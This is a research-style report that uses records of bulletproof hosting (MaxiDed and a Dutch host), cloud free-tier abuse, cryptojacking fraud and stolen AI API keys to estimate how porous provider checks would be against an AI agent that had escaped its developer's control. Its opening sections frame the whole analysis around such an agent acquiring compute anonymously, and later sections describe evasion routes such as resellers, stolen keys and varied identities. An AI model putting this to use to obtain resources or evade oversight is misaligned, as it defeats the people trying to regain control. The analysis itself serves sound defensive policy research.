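# Cybercrime infrastructure as evidence on how well compute and payment providers stop anonymous actors

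## The checks between an anonymous actor and a running server

Cybercrime infrastructure is the servers, network addresses, online accounts and payment channels that people use for spam, fraud, malware and extortion. Criminals own little of it. They rent much of it from ordinary companies, often through middlemen, and hijack much of the rest. Hosting companies, cloud providers, card networks and banks have tried for more than two decades to keep criminals out, with mixed success, and there is a long record of the results.

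That record has recently found a second use in arguments about AI. An AI agent (a program built on a language model that plans and acts over many steps) runs on hardware that people own and reaches the world through services that people operate. Some researchers argue that this dependence limits *loss of control*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control impossible or extremely costly to regain. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues point out in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) that an agent that had escaped its developer would have to buy or steal computing power. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that services already require accounts and that authenticated payment ties a user to an identity. How reassuring this is remains debatable, and Bollinger and colleagues note that commercial access to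 AI models is currently available under a pseudonym. Criminals have faced the same checks for years, so their experience offers some evidence of how well the checks work.

A *chokepoint* is a service that an actor must use and whose operator can refuse the actor or cut it off. *Bulletproof Hosting* (Arnold, 2026) gives a good test for one: the service is essential, hard to obtain independently, and available from only a few sources. A host with a hundred interchangeable competitors does badly on the third criterion, because a customer it refuses can use another host. *Porosity* is how easily unwanted actors get through a chokepoint. An *accountable human* is an identifiable person or firm whom others can bill, sue or arrest for what an account does. Most of the checks below are attempts to find an accountable human.

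### From sign-up to complaint

*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, distinguishes three ways a malicious actor can reach a server: signing up like any other customer, signing up with a stolen card or identity, or taking over a real customer's account. An actor who takes over an account skips the first few checks because the real customer has already passed them.

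New customers start by giving a name. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), compute providers already hold each customer's name, billing address, card data, internet (IP) addresses, device identifiers, language and times of access. They collect this for billing, and some of it is just what the customer typed in. A know-your-customer (KYC) check tests whether the name belongs to the person giving it. In *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies urge internet providers to ask prospective customers for authenticated proof of identity, company details, and bank details that the customer confirms with a one-cent payment. Hosts have been slower to adopt such checks. In *How hosting providers can battle fraudulent sign-ups* (2012), Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists of abusive networks, reserved passport scans for extreme cases and warned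 that some criminals submit stolen or forged documents.

A customer's false name does a host almost no harm by itself, and much of any later harm falls on strangers. That is the usual argument for legally requiring hosts to check identity, which governments have only partly done. The US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, but the AI policy database AGORA lists the rule as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. A narrower set of US export rules followed in November 2026, covering overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran and Cuba, according to V³ Aware's *Trump administration issues end-user ID rule for overseas data centers*. Russian hosts, facing strict new identification rules, asked their government to exempt foreign clients, as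 the technology news site CNews reported in *Провайдеры просят власти смягчить правила верификации иностранцев* (2026). The same customer may therefore have to show documents in one country but only fill in a web form in another.

The next check comes when the customer opens an account, and cheap hosts leave this decision entirely to software. The software can check the customer's email address and phone number, compare the IP address with lists of known bad ones, and compare all the customer's details with the host's own list of banned customers. Many hosts send the customer a code to enter on the site. In 2012, Spamhaus recommended showing the code on the screen and having the customer send it in, because disposable email and text services can receive messages but cannot send them. CISA and its partners repeated the advice thirteen years later, which suggests either that it works or that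 few hosts had adopted it. Spamhaus also found that banned customers often came back with a new name and postal address but the same email or IP address, though it would be unwise to count on such carelessness now.

A mistake at this step takes up staff time, and there can be many of them. Some hosts told Spamhaus that half of all their new subscriptions were fraudulent. This does not show what share of fraudulent attempts succeeded, which is the figure needed to judge how well the checks work.

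The next check is at payment, where the bank that issued the card also checks the transaction and, under a protocol called 3-D Secure, can ask the cardholder to confirm the purchase. This is also the first step where a host's mistakes quickly lose it money. If the card was stolen, the real cardholder disputes the charge, the bank reverses it (a *chargeback*), and the host goes unpaid for the server time. Spamhaus advises hosts to use 3-D Secure, to refuse cryptocurrency, and to consider making customers from high-fraud countries pay for six months in advance by a method that is hard to reverse. Prepayment makes a criminal who expects to lose the account within days pay for months of service they won't receive, while an honest customer loses only some flexibility.

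Several contracts may separate the company that takes payment for a server from the company that owns it. Some sellers are *bulletproof hosts*, firms that knowingly rent to abusers and help them stay online despite complaints. CISA and its partners report that these firms increasingly resell servers leased or stolen from legitimate companies, which may not know. The *upstream provider*, the company that leases servers to the reseller, has then vetted the reseller but not the unknown number of customers renting from it.

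A hosting business also needs internet addresses and a connection, and some of these are harder to get than others. Registering a company and a network is fairly easy. According to CISA, a host whose network identifier is widely blocked can get a new one in two to five business days and move its addresses to it. IPv4 addresses, the older and scarcer type, are harder to get because the official registries have long waiting lists. New hosts go to brokers instead, which is why Arnold identifies address brokers and network carriers as the chokepoints worth pressing. If a broker or carrier keeps serving bulletproof hosts or ignores reports about them, Spamhaus blocklists its networks too, which also harms its honest customers. Arnold writes that even the most stubborn of these firms eventually give in. That claim calls for some caution, since Arnold is describing Spamhaus's blocklist on Spamhaus's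 blog, but the mechanism is plausible because blocklisting hurts the firm that could have refused the bad customer.

The last check comes once the server is running, when victims, police and blocklist operators complain to the host's abuse desk. The desk can also watch the traffic for patterns that honest customers rarely produce. Spamhaus advises hosts to cut off traffic on the first credible report and then try to reach the customer, though customers who signed up fraudulently usually never reply. Bulletproof hosts ignore complaints or burden the complainant with paperwork. The nine agencies suggest that internet providers respond by blocking a network's malicious addresses for a fixed period, such as ninety days, and renewing the block until someone confirms that the abusive customers have gone.

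Mistakes do the most harm at this stage, whether a host is too lenient or too strict. Spamhaus describes a host that failed for years to enforce its own rules. A spammer who had become its largest customer got the host's entire network blocked, and many other customers left. A host that cuts people off too readily loses honest customers, so it has reason to ask questions before closing an account. Some AI companies now do this. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it might ask some users for a government identity document and a selfie, but only where it had flagged an account without banning it, as SC Media reported in *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). This kind of check shortens the time that abusive accounts stay open but doesn't prevent them from being opened.

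### Four measures of porosity

That difference, between stopping an account and shortening its life, is worth putting into numbers. Four are enough:

- *p*, the pass rate: the share of attempts to open an account that succeed
- *T*, the mean account lifetime: the average number of days from opening to removal
- *c*, the cost per attempt, whether or not it succeeds
- *r*, the number of attempts per day

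An operation that makes *r* attempts a day gains *r* × *p* new accounts a day. If it has *N* live accounts and each lasts *T* days on average, it loses about *N* / *T* of them a day. The stock stops growing when gains equal losses, that is when *r* × *p* = *N* / *T*, which gives

**live accounts = r × p × T**

The operation spends *r* × *c* a day on attempts. Dividing that by the number of live accounts, *r* cancels and leaves

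**cost per account-day = c / (p × T)**

In a hypothetical case, someone tries to open 200 accounts a day, each attempt costs $2, and 5% succeed, which yields 10 new accounts a day. If each account survives for 10 days, the person has a steady stock of 100 accounts, and the $400 daily spending comes to $4 per account per day.

If the host improves its sign-up check so that *p* falls to 2.5%, the stock drops to 50 and the price doubles to $8. The result is the same if the host leaves sign-up alone and its abuse desk works twice as fast, so that *T* falls to 5 days. Doing both leaves 25 accounts at $16. So a check that lets some accounts through every day can still limit scale, and a slow abuse desk can cancel the benefit of a strict sign-up check.

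The operation can, however, make up for a lower *p* by raising *r*. Going back to 100 accounts after the first improvement takes 400 attempts a day and $800. Whether that is possible depends on money and on the supply of fresh identities, cards and phone numbers, since a host that keeps a blocklist makes each set of details hard to use twice. A short *T* also does the operation little harm if replacement is cheap. The Commerce Department had something like this in mind when it pointed to the "temporary registration and ease of replacement" of rented servers, in a passage that MeriTalk quotes.

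Price is also a weaker limit than it looks. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent would run up about $75 a day in model usage fees. If one fraudulent account could supply that much service, then with the invented values of *c* and *T* above, the pass rate would have to fall below 0.3% before cheating cost more than paying the bill. Usage limits on new accounts help because they force the cheat to hold many accounts instead of one.

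The formulas also describe averages, but an actor that needs only one account cares about the chance of getting at least one. At a 5% pass rate, 14 attempts make that chance better than even, and 200 make success practically certain. The mean lifetime can also mislead. If nine accounts in ten last a single day and the tenth lasts 91 days, the average is still 10 days and the stock is still 100, but 91 of the accounts active on any given day are long-lived. An abuse desk that closed the short-lived accounts even faster would barely reduce the stock.

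*p* is the pass rate for the whole chain of checks. It equals the product of the pass rates for the separate steps only if each rate is measured among attempts that passed the step before. For example, if half of all attempts pass the identity check, 40% of those pass payment and a quarter of those survive the first review, *p* is 5%. Someone with a complete stolen identity and a matching card may pass every step about as easily as the first, so multiplying pass rates from separate tests of each check will tend to underestimate *p*.

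Real values for these four numbers are scattered over very different kinds of evidence:

- seized records of a bulletproof hosting business
- case reports of fraudulent cloud accounts and stolen access to AI models
- network measurements of hijacked devices, of relays through household connections, and of cryptocurrency mining on other people's machines
- statistics on stolen cards used online
- experiments on telling automated visitors from human ones
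- undercover tests of identity checks
- bank and police records on money mules, the people whose accounts carry criminal proceeds
- before-and-after studies of takedowns and payment cut-offs

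## Seized records of a bulletproof hosting business

Bulletproof hosts have twice changed how they get servers, IP addresses and internet connections since the mid-2000s, and each change made the business harder to observe from outside. Researchers could only guess at much of what went on inside these firms until 2018, when police seized the customer database of MaxiDed, a large bulletproof host.

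### From own networks to other people's

Well-known early hosts such as McColo and the Russian Business Network were easy to find because they ran their own networks and put criminal customers directly on them. Every network on the internet has a number and a published set of addresses, so researchers could count the blocklisted addresses in each network and see which networks had far too many. Routing data also helped because, according to *CyberBunker 2.0* (2021), hosts of this kind often change upstream carriers, for instance when carriers cancel their contracts after complaints. Once a network had a bad reputation, blocklist operators could block all of it and carriers could disconnect it without affecting many honest customers.

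Many hosts responded by renting servers from ordinary providers and reselling them. A criminal server now sat among many legitimate ones, so its provider's overall abuse count stayed low, and blocking the whole provider would also have cut off its legitimate customers. *Under the Shadow of Sunshine* (Alrwais, Liao and colleagues, 2017) was the first systematic study of this arrangement. Of about 30,000 blocklisted addresses from three days in July 2016, the team found only 50 in networks that a standard reputation ranking would have marked as bulletproof.

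The researchers easily became resellers by applying to two providers under a false name and address, with a working phone number. Within days they had servers from both. One provider confirmed the phone number by text message, and the other insisted on a phone call that was mostly a sales pitch. Two attempts are far too few to estimate a pass rate. A bulletproof host that the same team approached was more suspicious than either provider. It asked how they had heard of the service and why they spoke no Russian, then returned their bitcoin because it took them for security researchers.

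Alrwais and colleagues also built a detector for the new arrangement. A provider that hands a block of addresses to a reseller is supposed to record this in Whois, the public register of address holders. The detector therefore classified each recorded block separately instead of the whole network, using 14 features such as how quickly the websites on the block came and went. In tests it found 98% of the malicious blocks, and 1.5% of the blocks it flagged were innocent. The malicious examples came from Spamhaus's lists, so the 98% measures how well the detector recognised the kind of block Spamhaus had already found. Over nine months of real records, it flagged about 39,000 blocks in 3,200 networks.

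The method worked only if providers recorded their resellers honestly, a weakness the team acknowledged. It also required that a reseller exist, and on MaxiDed there often wasn't one.

### MaxiDed and its books

MaxiDed was a marketplace where outside merchants advertised servers they had found on ordinary hosting companies' websites. The merchants listed each server at a higher price and ticked boxes for the kinds of abuse that the buyer could commit with it. The customer paid MaxiDed in advance. MaxiDed kept 20% and passed the rest to the merchant, who only then rented the server. Customers did not know that the merchants existed. Most merchants apparently had no reseller agreement with the hosting company and bought at retail. Trend Micro's *The Hacker Infrastructure and Underground Hosting* describes many bulletproof hosts as marketplaces that own no servers, so the model was not unique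 to MaxiDed.

Dutch and Thai police seized MaxiDed's servers in May 2018 and arrested two men, allegedly its owner and its administrator. The Dutch investigators got the database running again and gave researchers access to it. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) analysed its records of offers, orders, servers and payments from January 2011 until the seizure.

Criminals may keep false records, so the team compared the database with outside evidence. Police had tapped the main server for more than two years before the raid, and the intercepted data agreed with the seized data. Every server offer in archived copies of MaxiDed's shop from 2015 to 2018 also appeared in the database. For a sample of more than 50 offers, the internal prices matched those on the suppliers' own websites. The check on payments was weaker. Investigators had ten days of records for one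 wallet at WebMoney, an online payment service, and these matched 17 of the 31 WebMoney payments in the database for those days. The other 14 could have gone through other wallets. The database also had some internal faults, such as a 76-day gap in orders in 2011 and server orders (2.9% of the total) that referred to offers missing from it, but most of these faults date from the firm's first two years. None of this suggests that anyone falsified the records.

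Merchants listed 56,113 server offers on MaxiDed over seven years, and 14,931 of them explicitly allowed some abuse. MaxiDed itself supplied almost none of those and left the dealings with upstream providers to 14 outside merchants. Two merchants made 89% of the abuse-allowing offers and 70% of the sales. Noroozian and colleagues think removing these two would have disrupted the supply, but nobody could have identified them without MaxiDed's internal records, and they could have moved to another marketplace.

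The upstream providers were an even worse chokepoint. The team traced the addresses of servers sold by five suppliers, who together made 94% of the abuse-allowing sales, to 394 hosting companies. Fifteen of these companies hosted half of the abuse-allowing servers, and 57 hosted 80%. If all fifteen had expelled the merchants, it would have caused some inconvenience, but hundreds of other companies were already in use. The two biggest merchants shared only five of the fifteen, so these companies probably offered nothing the merchants could not get elsewhere. Ordinary server rental has so many sources that it clearly fails Arnold's test of a chokepoint.

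At MaxiDed, the median virtual server cost $25 a month without permission for abuse and $35 with it, a markup of 40%. For dedicated servers (whole physical machines), the medians were $95 and $146, a markup of 54%. These comparisons don't match the hardware beyond separating virtual from dedicated servers, so permission alone may have cost somewhat more or less. Either way, a customer could avoid every upstream provider's sign-up checks and rent from a seller who expected complaints for tens of dollars a month. MaxiDed asked customers where they lived but let them leave the answer blank.

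### How often the servers went down

Upstream providers shut down some servers, and the database recorded when. The figures below come from Noroozian and colleagues, who grouped each server by the riskiest activity it allowed.

| What the server allowed | Median monthly price | Median lease | Share ended early | Median days lost when ended early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abuse | $50 | 91 days | 16% | 10 |
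| File sharing, streaming, adult content | $67 | 92 days | 18% | 23 |
| Chained VPNs, file-sharing servers known as seedboxes | $55 | 90 days | 23% | 28 |
| Gambling, counterfeit pharmacies, link spam | $108 | 61 days | 20% | 13 |
| Scanning the internet for open machines | $164 | 46 days | 15% | 3 |
| Sending traffic with a forged source address | $174 | 31 days | 19% | 6 |

In every group, upstream providers ended at most 23% of the servers early. They ended about 20% of all the servers that allowed abuse, four percentage points more than for servers that did not. The gap is small partly because some customers bought the cheaper servers, which did not allow abuse, and abused them anyway. This annoyed MaxiDed's staff, who wanted those customers to pay the higher price.

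The percentages are similar for every kind of abuse, but the riskier leases were much shorter, so upstream providers removed those servers faster. If every lease had been of median length, they would have removed 19% of address-forging servers within 31 days and 18% of file-sharing servers within 92, which makes the daily rate about three times as high for address forging. A faster response is desirable there because forged source addresses are typically used in attacks that flood a victim with traffic. Removal was still slow, since at that rate an address-forging server would have lasted almost five months on average if its customer had kept renewing. That average is the closest equivalent to the account lifetime *T* in the MaxiDed data.

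When an upstream provider shut a server down, the customer lost whatever remained of the lease, because MaxiDed and the merchant had been paid in advance and gave no refund. Customers limited this loss by taking short leases for risky work and treating servers as disposable. Someone who paid for 31 days of address forging had a 19% chance of losing about 6 of them, an expected loss of roughly 4% of the money. The same rough calculation gives about 7% for the chained-VPN group and less than 5% for all the others. Moving to a new server also took time, and MaxiDed sometimes charged an "abuse fee" to switch a suspended server back on, $300 in one exchange. Even so, takedowns were more a small added expense for customers than a barrier. They cost the sellers almost nothing, since a customer whose server had gone was likely to want another.

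The prepayment that Spamhaus recommends to honest hosts covers six months, whereas MaxiDed's riskiest customers typically committed themselves for one.

Removal depended on somebody noticing the abuse and tracing it to the right party, which outside methods did poorly in the study. To test the Whois-based detector, Noroozian and colleagues picked 22 reputable providers from the 57 that hosted most of the servers, and looked up ten abuse-allowing servers at each. For 76% of these servers, Whois listed no reseller or other customer holding the addresses, so any abuse counted against the provider as a whole. The other 24% had such an entry, but none pointed to MaxiDed. The true share of untraceable servers may have been higher, since the team chose providers that were more likely than most to keep proper records.

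Blocklists did no better when the team compared the addresses and domains of MaxiDed's customers with several leading lists. The list with the most matches in 2016 contained 85 of 985 addresses, and the best in 2017 contained 40 of 906. The team calls this disappointing, which is a little unfair because the lists cover spam, phishing, malware and botnet control servers, whereas many MaxiDed customers were sharing files or streaming pirated video. Still, a customer of this host ran little risk of appearing on any given list.

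### A cheap service and a poor business

MaxiDed earned little from bulletproof hosting, which security researchers had generally assumed was lucrative. It took in about $3.4 million in more than seven years. After paying merchants and upstream providers, it had $280,618 left to cover wages, offices and equipment. The firm made $278,266 in 2013 but only $7,111 in 2016, and it lost $306,048 in 2017.

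Most merchants did badly too. Three of the 14 received no money, and the two largest suppliers received most of the $1.6 million that MaxiDed paid out. Customers bought only 3,066 of the 14,931 abuse-allowing offers, about a fifth. With so many similar servers on sale, merchants had to compete on price.

Noroozian and colleagues conclude that a lack of customers, not servers, limited the business. They also see its thin margins as a possible weakness, since even a small rise in costs might have made the firm unprofitable.

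MaxiDed was already losing money in 2017, but its owners had a good reason to keep it running. They also ran a file-sharing site, a major distributor of child sexual abuse material, on servers that they rented through their own marketplace and never paid for. Had they paid the $399,123 they owed, the hosting business would have shown a surplus of about $680,000. The file-sharing site earned about $4.4 million between 2013 and 2018. *Platforms in Everything* suggests that MaxiDed may have been worth more to its owners as a source of cheap servers than as a business. Raising the cost of hosting would do little to deter owners who profit mainly from what they host.

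Low revenues also don't prove that the checks on criminals were working. Few people may have needed MaxiDed because they could rent servers under false names themselves or use hijacked ones. We can't tell from the database whether this was the reason or whether there were simply few criminals.

### PayPal, WebMoney and bitcoin

MaxiDed offered 23 payment methods over the years, and customers used 20 of them. It had trouble with some, including PayPal, which became much harder to use during 2015. MaxiDed then restricted PayPal to certain customers and dropped it in early 2018. The study interprets this as a response to PayPal's countermeasures, which is likely, although its evidence comes only from MaxiDed's side.

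PayPal's restrictions had little effect on MaxiDed's business. Revenue rose from $419,739 in 2014 to $615,046 in 2015 and $733,151 in 2016, just as PayPal was becoming difficult to use. Customers could also pay with WebMoney, which worked for almost the whole life of the business and brought in 44% of revenue. Bitcoin brought in 39% and was about to overtake WebMoney when the police arrived. The first large move to bitcoin came at the end of 2013, before the worst of the trouble with PayPal, so PayPal's restrictions can't have been the only cause. Around the end of 2017 MaxiDed added eight more cryptocurrencies, which made it less dependent on any single one.

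Noroozian and colleagues think that WebMoney would have been a workable chokepoint in the early years and that cryptocurrency later made payments much harder to interrupt. But their data show that while cryptocurrency changed how customers paid MaxiDed, the business still paid its merchants only through WebMoney and one other payment company. As late as 2018, those two firms could have interrupted payments to nearly everyone who supplied the servers that allowed abuse. The interruption might have been short, since the merchants might have accepted bitcoin instead.

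### What the books leave out

Seized records are unusually good evidence because they show what people actually bought, what they paid and how long each server lasted. This database also includes servers that nobody had noticed, which a survey of blocklists would miss.

The study gives good evidence on how long servers lasted and what they cost, but almost none on how hard they were to get, which matters most for judging sign-up checks. The records follow a server only from when MaxiDed offered it for sale. They don't show how merchants opened their accounts with the 394 upstream providers, what names and payment methods they used, or how often a provider turned them away. The pass rate *p* is therefore unknown. One of the two largest merchants got into 276 companies, but might have failed at ten others or at a thousand.

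MaxiDed was also only one firm, and an exceptionally large one. It advertised 2,921 packages that allowed abuse, while the largest of the five other hosts the team compared it with had 55. A firm that police raid may be unusual in other ways too. The records stop in May 2018, so they don't reflect any later tightening of sign-up checks.

### Inside a second host

*Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) analyses another seized database and names only one earlier study of a bulletproof host from the inside, the one on MaxiDed. Its data came from a Dutch hosting company that the country's fiscal investigators raided in September 2020. Unlike MaxiDed, the company had its own data centre and IP addresses, and it was still in business in 2025.

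The study examines how the host handled complaints, which the MaxiDed paper did not. Over nine years the company received 1.3 million abuse reports and warned the customer in 2.6% of cases. More than three quarters of the reports were about copyright, which the company mostly ignored. Without those, the warning rate was just under 10%. It was about 46% for child sexual abuse material, 19% for spam, 9% for malware, phishing and password-guessing attacks, and 4% for scanning and comment spam. These are rates of warning, not removal. The researchers found only four customers the company removed for abuse, all for flooding attacks, which also strained its own network.

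The company's response depended heavily on who complained. Automated reports from individual victims rarely led to action. Reports from Spamhaus led to a warning in 60% of spam cases and 84% of cases involving attacks and botnet control servers, because Spamhaus could blocklist the whole company. It did so in 2011, and the company complained to a customer that "thousands of people can't email because of you". Staff also responded to Level 3, a carrier that could have disconnected the company, and to the Dutch government. The government's pressure over child abuse images coincided with a rise in the warning rate to 85% in 2020.

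These records come from a firm under pressure and give some independent support to Arnold's claim about blocklisting. But the company gave in only as far as it had to. Bijmans and colleagues found that it also helped listed customers send email through addresses that were not yet blocked. The pressure worked because the company had a network to lose. MaxiDed had no network, so anyone wanting to pressure it in the same way would have had to start with its 394 suppliers.

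The Dutch records also cast doubt on the older method of identifying bad hosts by their routing. Bijmans and colleagues compared the company with three other notorious hosts and three reputable ones. Short-lived address announcements, a supposed warning sign, were less common at the company than at the reputable hosts. 43% of the company's announcements lasted less than half a year, against 47% to 81% at the reputable hosts. The only pattern that clearly separated the two groups was that the bad hosts withdrew large parts of their address space every year, while the reputable ones withdrew hardly any.

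More records may become usable. *Hackers leak data from major bulletproof hosting provider* (Cimpanu, 2025) reports that a large Russian host's internal files were stolen and published. The files list its past customers, the services they bought and what they hosted. The U.S. Department of Justice has charged the people behind that host and alleges that it also used servers in China, Finland, the Netherlands and the United States. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) describes the same operation from the outside in April 2026, when 2,240 customer domains ran through 179 addresses. The relays behind those addresses came from 19 hosting companies. One company supplied 29 relays, and some supplied only one.

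## Case reports of fraudulent cloud accounts and stolen AI model access

Case reports provide some of the information missing from MaxiDed's records about how people using false names get accounts at ordinary providers. Security companies write these reports when they find a criminal's tools, prosecutors when they charge somebody, and victims when they get a bill they can't explain.

The reports describe two main ways of getting access. Some people open accounts under false names, sometimes with stolen or invalid cards. They have to get past the sign-up checks, and if they never pay, the provider loses the money. Others steal an *API key*, a string of characters that lets a program use a cloud service or an AI model on a customer's account without anyone logging in. As with an account takeover, the thief skips the sign-up checks, and the provider bills the customer.

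### Use now, pay later

Both routes are more profitable because cloud and AI companies often meter each customer's usage and bill for it at the end of the billing period. This suits honest customers, who often can't predict how much they will need. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explained in 2026 that many AI providers set no limit on an account's usage because a limit could interrupt the customer's work. A dishonest customer can therefore use thousands of dollars of computing in a month and never pay. Bakouch calls this pay-as-you-go abuse in *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business*.

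Honest customers, for their part, learn late what a thief is spending on their account. Amazon's cost data lag behind actual use by up to 24 hours, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, and Amazon's budget alerts rely on those data. An alert can therefore arrive a day after the spending that triggered it. Leaving caps aside, the value someone can take is

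**value taken = rate of use × time until someone stops it**

If a thief runs up $1,000 an hour in charges and the cost data arrives 24 hours late, the bill reaches $24,000 even if the customer set the alert at one dollar and reacts to it at once. A quota on the account lowers the hourly charges, and faster monitoring shortens the delay. A spending cap limits the total, but only if the provider enforces it during use instead of waiting for the cost data.

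### PurpleUrchin: many accounts, little computing

Abuse of free trials is evidence of what a usage cap can achieve. Several platforms give software developers some free computing to build and test their code, and cryptocurrency miners learned early that they could mine with it. The Record's *Crypto mining gangs are running amok on free cloud computing platforms* listed GitHub, GitLab, Microsoft Azure and seven other services abused this way, and described groups that registered a new account each time a trial ran out. *Robbery on DevOps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found 1,974 cases of such mining between 2014 and 2021, involving 607 GitHub accounts, and estimated the revenue at $20,000 a month.

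The best-documented campaign is PurpleUrchin, which two security companies investigated within a few months of each other. Morin (2022), in *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions*, reported that Sysdig had found more than 30 accounts at GitHub, 2,000 at Heroku and 900 at Buddy, all platforms for building or running software. For *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, published in January 2023, Unit 42 collected more than 250 gigabytes of the operation's own data and counted over 130,000 accounts, 100,723 of them at Heroku. Unit 42's Heroku count was about fifty times Sysdig's, probably because it had more of the group's files. An operation's reported size depends heavily on how much of it the investigators saw.

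The group was creating three to five GitHub accounts a minute at its peak in November 2022, just after Sysdig made the campaign public on 25 October. That is between 4,300 and 7,200 accounts a day, but the group can't have kept it up for long, because Unit 42 found only about 30,000 accounts outside Heroku, at most about a week's output.

Each account provided very little computing. GitHub's free tier allowed 2,000 minutes a month, or about 33 hours, on a machine with two processor cores, so keeping one such machine busy for a month would take 22 accounts. If all 130,000 accounts had the same allowance and each used it up once, the total would equal about 500 of these machines running for a year. That is about a thousand processor cores, which fit in a single rack of modern servers. Mining can use computing in such small pieces because it splits easily into independent jobs, but the accounts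 would have been useless to anyone who needed one large machine for several weeks.

The earnings were also tiny. Morin estimated that PurpleUrchin would need several thousand free accounts to earn $137, and that the same computing would cost a paying GitHub customer about $103,000, or roughly $750 for every dollar earned. Clark (2023), also writing for Sysdig, cites the same campaign in *Google's Vertex AI Platform Gets Freejacked* as evidence that a dollar of profit can mean a $53 loss for the provider. The two ratios are hard to reconcile. The larger one is based on retail prices, which exceed what the computing costs GitHub, and on coins that were worth very little. The much higher revenue in the study by Li and colleagues also suggests that PurpleUrchin was unusually bad at making money.

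The group exceeded the free allowance on some of the accounts and left the bills unpaid, so Unit 42 inferred that the group had registered them with fake or stolen cards. One of the largest unpaid balances Unit 42 found was $190. It suspected that other accounts owed much more but gave no examples.

The platforms' sign-up checks worked badly against PurpleUrchin, but their quotas worked fairly well. The pass rate *p* is as unclear as it was for MaxiDed's merchants, because Unit 42 counted the accounts the group had created but had no count of failed attempts. It also didn't test how often the account-creation software worked. The 130,000 accounts could represent nearly every attempt or one in a hundred. The account lifetime *T* is also uncertain. Morin saw that the group used each GitHub project for only a day or two and that some then disappeared, but couldn't tell whether GitHub or the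 miners had removed them.

### Charles Parks: few accounts, a lot of computing

Charles Parks, who presented himself online as a cryptocurrency expert, persuaded two well-known cloud providers to raise his quotas. Between January and August 2021, he obtained more than $3.5 million worth of computing from them and used it to mine nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency. These figures come from prosecutors at the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, in *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme*. The prosecutors didn't name the providers, but DCD concluded from the indictment, in *Nebraska man indicted for defrauding two cloud providers in cryptojacking scheme*, that the one that lost $2.5 million was probably Amazon and the one that lost more than $969,000 was probably Microsoft.

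Parks registered accounts under various names, company affiliations and email addresses, including some from companies he ran. He falsely told one provider that he was building an online training business and wanted to serve 10,000 students at once. The providers approved higher levels of service and let him defer payment, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, in *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024). He deflected their questions about strange usage and mounting debts.

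Parks needed very few accounts. Reddick's *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking* reports from the indictment that he set up five at one of the two companies. If those five produced all of that company's loss, the average loss per account was about $500,000 if it was the first provider, or $190,000 if it was the second. Even the lower figure is a thousand times the $190 owed on a PurpleUrchin account. Parks also mined about 28 cents' worth of cryptocurrency for every dollar of computing he took, while PurpleUrchin, by Morin's estimate, earned about a tenth of a cent.

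The provider suspended accounts for non-payment and fraudulent activity. Prosecutors alleged that Parks was twice using a new account within a day of a suspension. A provider can detect this with a list of banned customers only if the new account shares some detail with the old one, and Parks varied the names and email addresses.

Police arrested Parks in April 2024, more than two and a half years after the scheme ended. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud that December, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz. Parks was hardly anonymous, since he had used his own companies' email domains, moved some of the proceeds through ordinary bank accounts and boasted on YouTube about his "really nice crypto script". Someone who hid better might have escaped arrest, but might also have found it harder to get hundreds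 of thousands of dollars of computing on credit.

### Stolen keys

A thief with a stolen key gets the same limits as its owner, without having to persuade anyone to grant them. Those limits can be very high if the owner is a large user of AI models.

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what advanced AI models can do, described such a theft from its own account. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server that was supposed to require a login. A software flaw silently switched the login off, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server, took the agents' key and spent three weeks using publicly available models on METR's account. The usage would have cost about $600,000 at commercial prices, but the models' developer had given METR the credits for free.

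That is about $28,600 a day. Bollinger and colleagues estimated $75 a day for a very active agent, so this key could have supported about 380 such agents for the three weeks.

METR gave three reasons for not noticing. Its evaluations normally use large amounts of model time and produce many odd error messages, most of them harmless, so staff had learned to disregard signs that would have alarmed a smaller user. Not all users could see on its internal dashboard when the model developer was refusing requests for exceeding the rate limit. And METR wasn't paying, so it saw no rising bill, and it could not set a spending limit on this kind of key.

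Smaller customers notice sooner but can still lose a lot. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid Amazon $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 for a single day after attackers stole its keys. Another stolen key cost a small Mexican software company $82,314 in about two days, compared with its usual $180 a month, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026). *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect who discovered $25,000 of unauthorised use only when opening the bill. The largest loss in Unit 42's cases was nearly $1 million, in a case where attackers used the exposed credentials within minutes.

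Amazon's cost data can lag by 24 hours, and the agency's entire loss occurred within that time, so a budget alert might have come too late to prevent any of it. The theft from METR lasted three weeks, and an alert that stopped it after one day would have prevented about 95% of the loss.

Victims may well have to pay for what the thief used. Unit 42 found that they have very little recourse, and Google had given the Mexican company no relief when Tech Newsday wrote about it. This gives providers mixed incentives. They bear the loss when a fraudulent account doesn't pay, but when a thief uses a real customer's key, they can still bill that customer, and the main consequence for them of detecting the theft slowly may be an angry customer.

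### Buying access from a reseller

Most people who want to use AI models under a false name can buy access from someone who has it, so they don't need to steal it themselves. Unit 42 describes a large grey market of resellers that offer popular models at a fraction of the official price, often on Chinese-language shopping sites. Buyers pay anonymously for the reseller's own credits, and the reseller forwards their requests to the real provider using keys it controls. Many customers are developers who want cheap access or live where the provider doesn't sell. As with MaxiDed, the provider never checks the person using the service.

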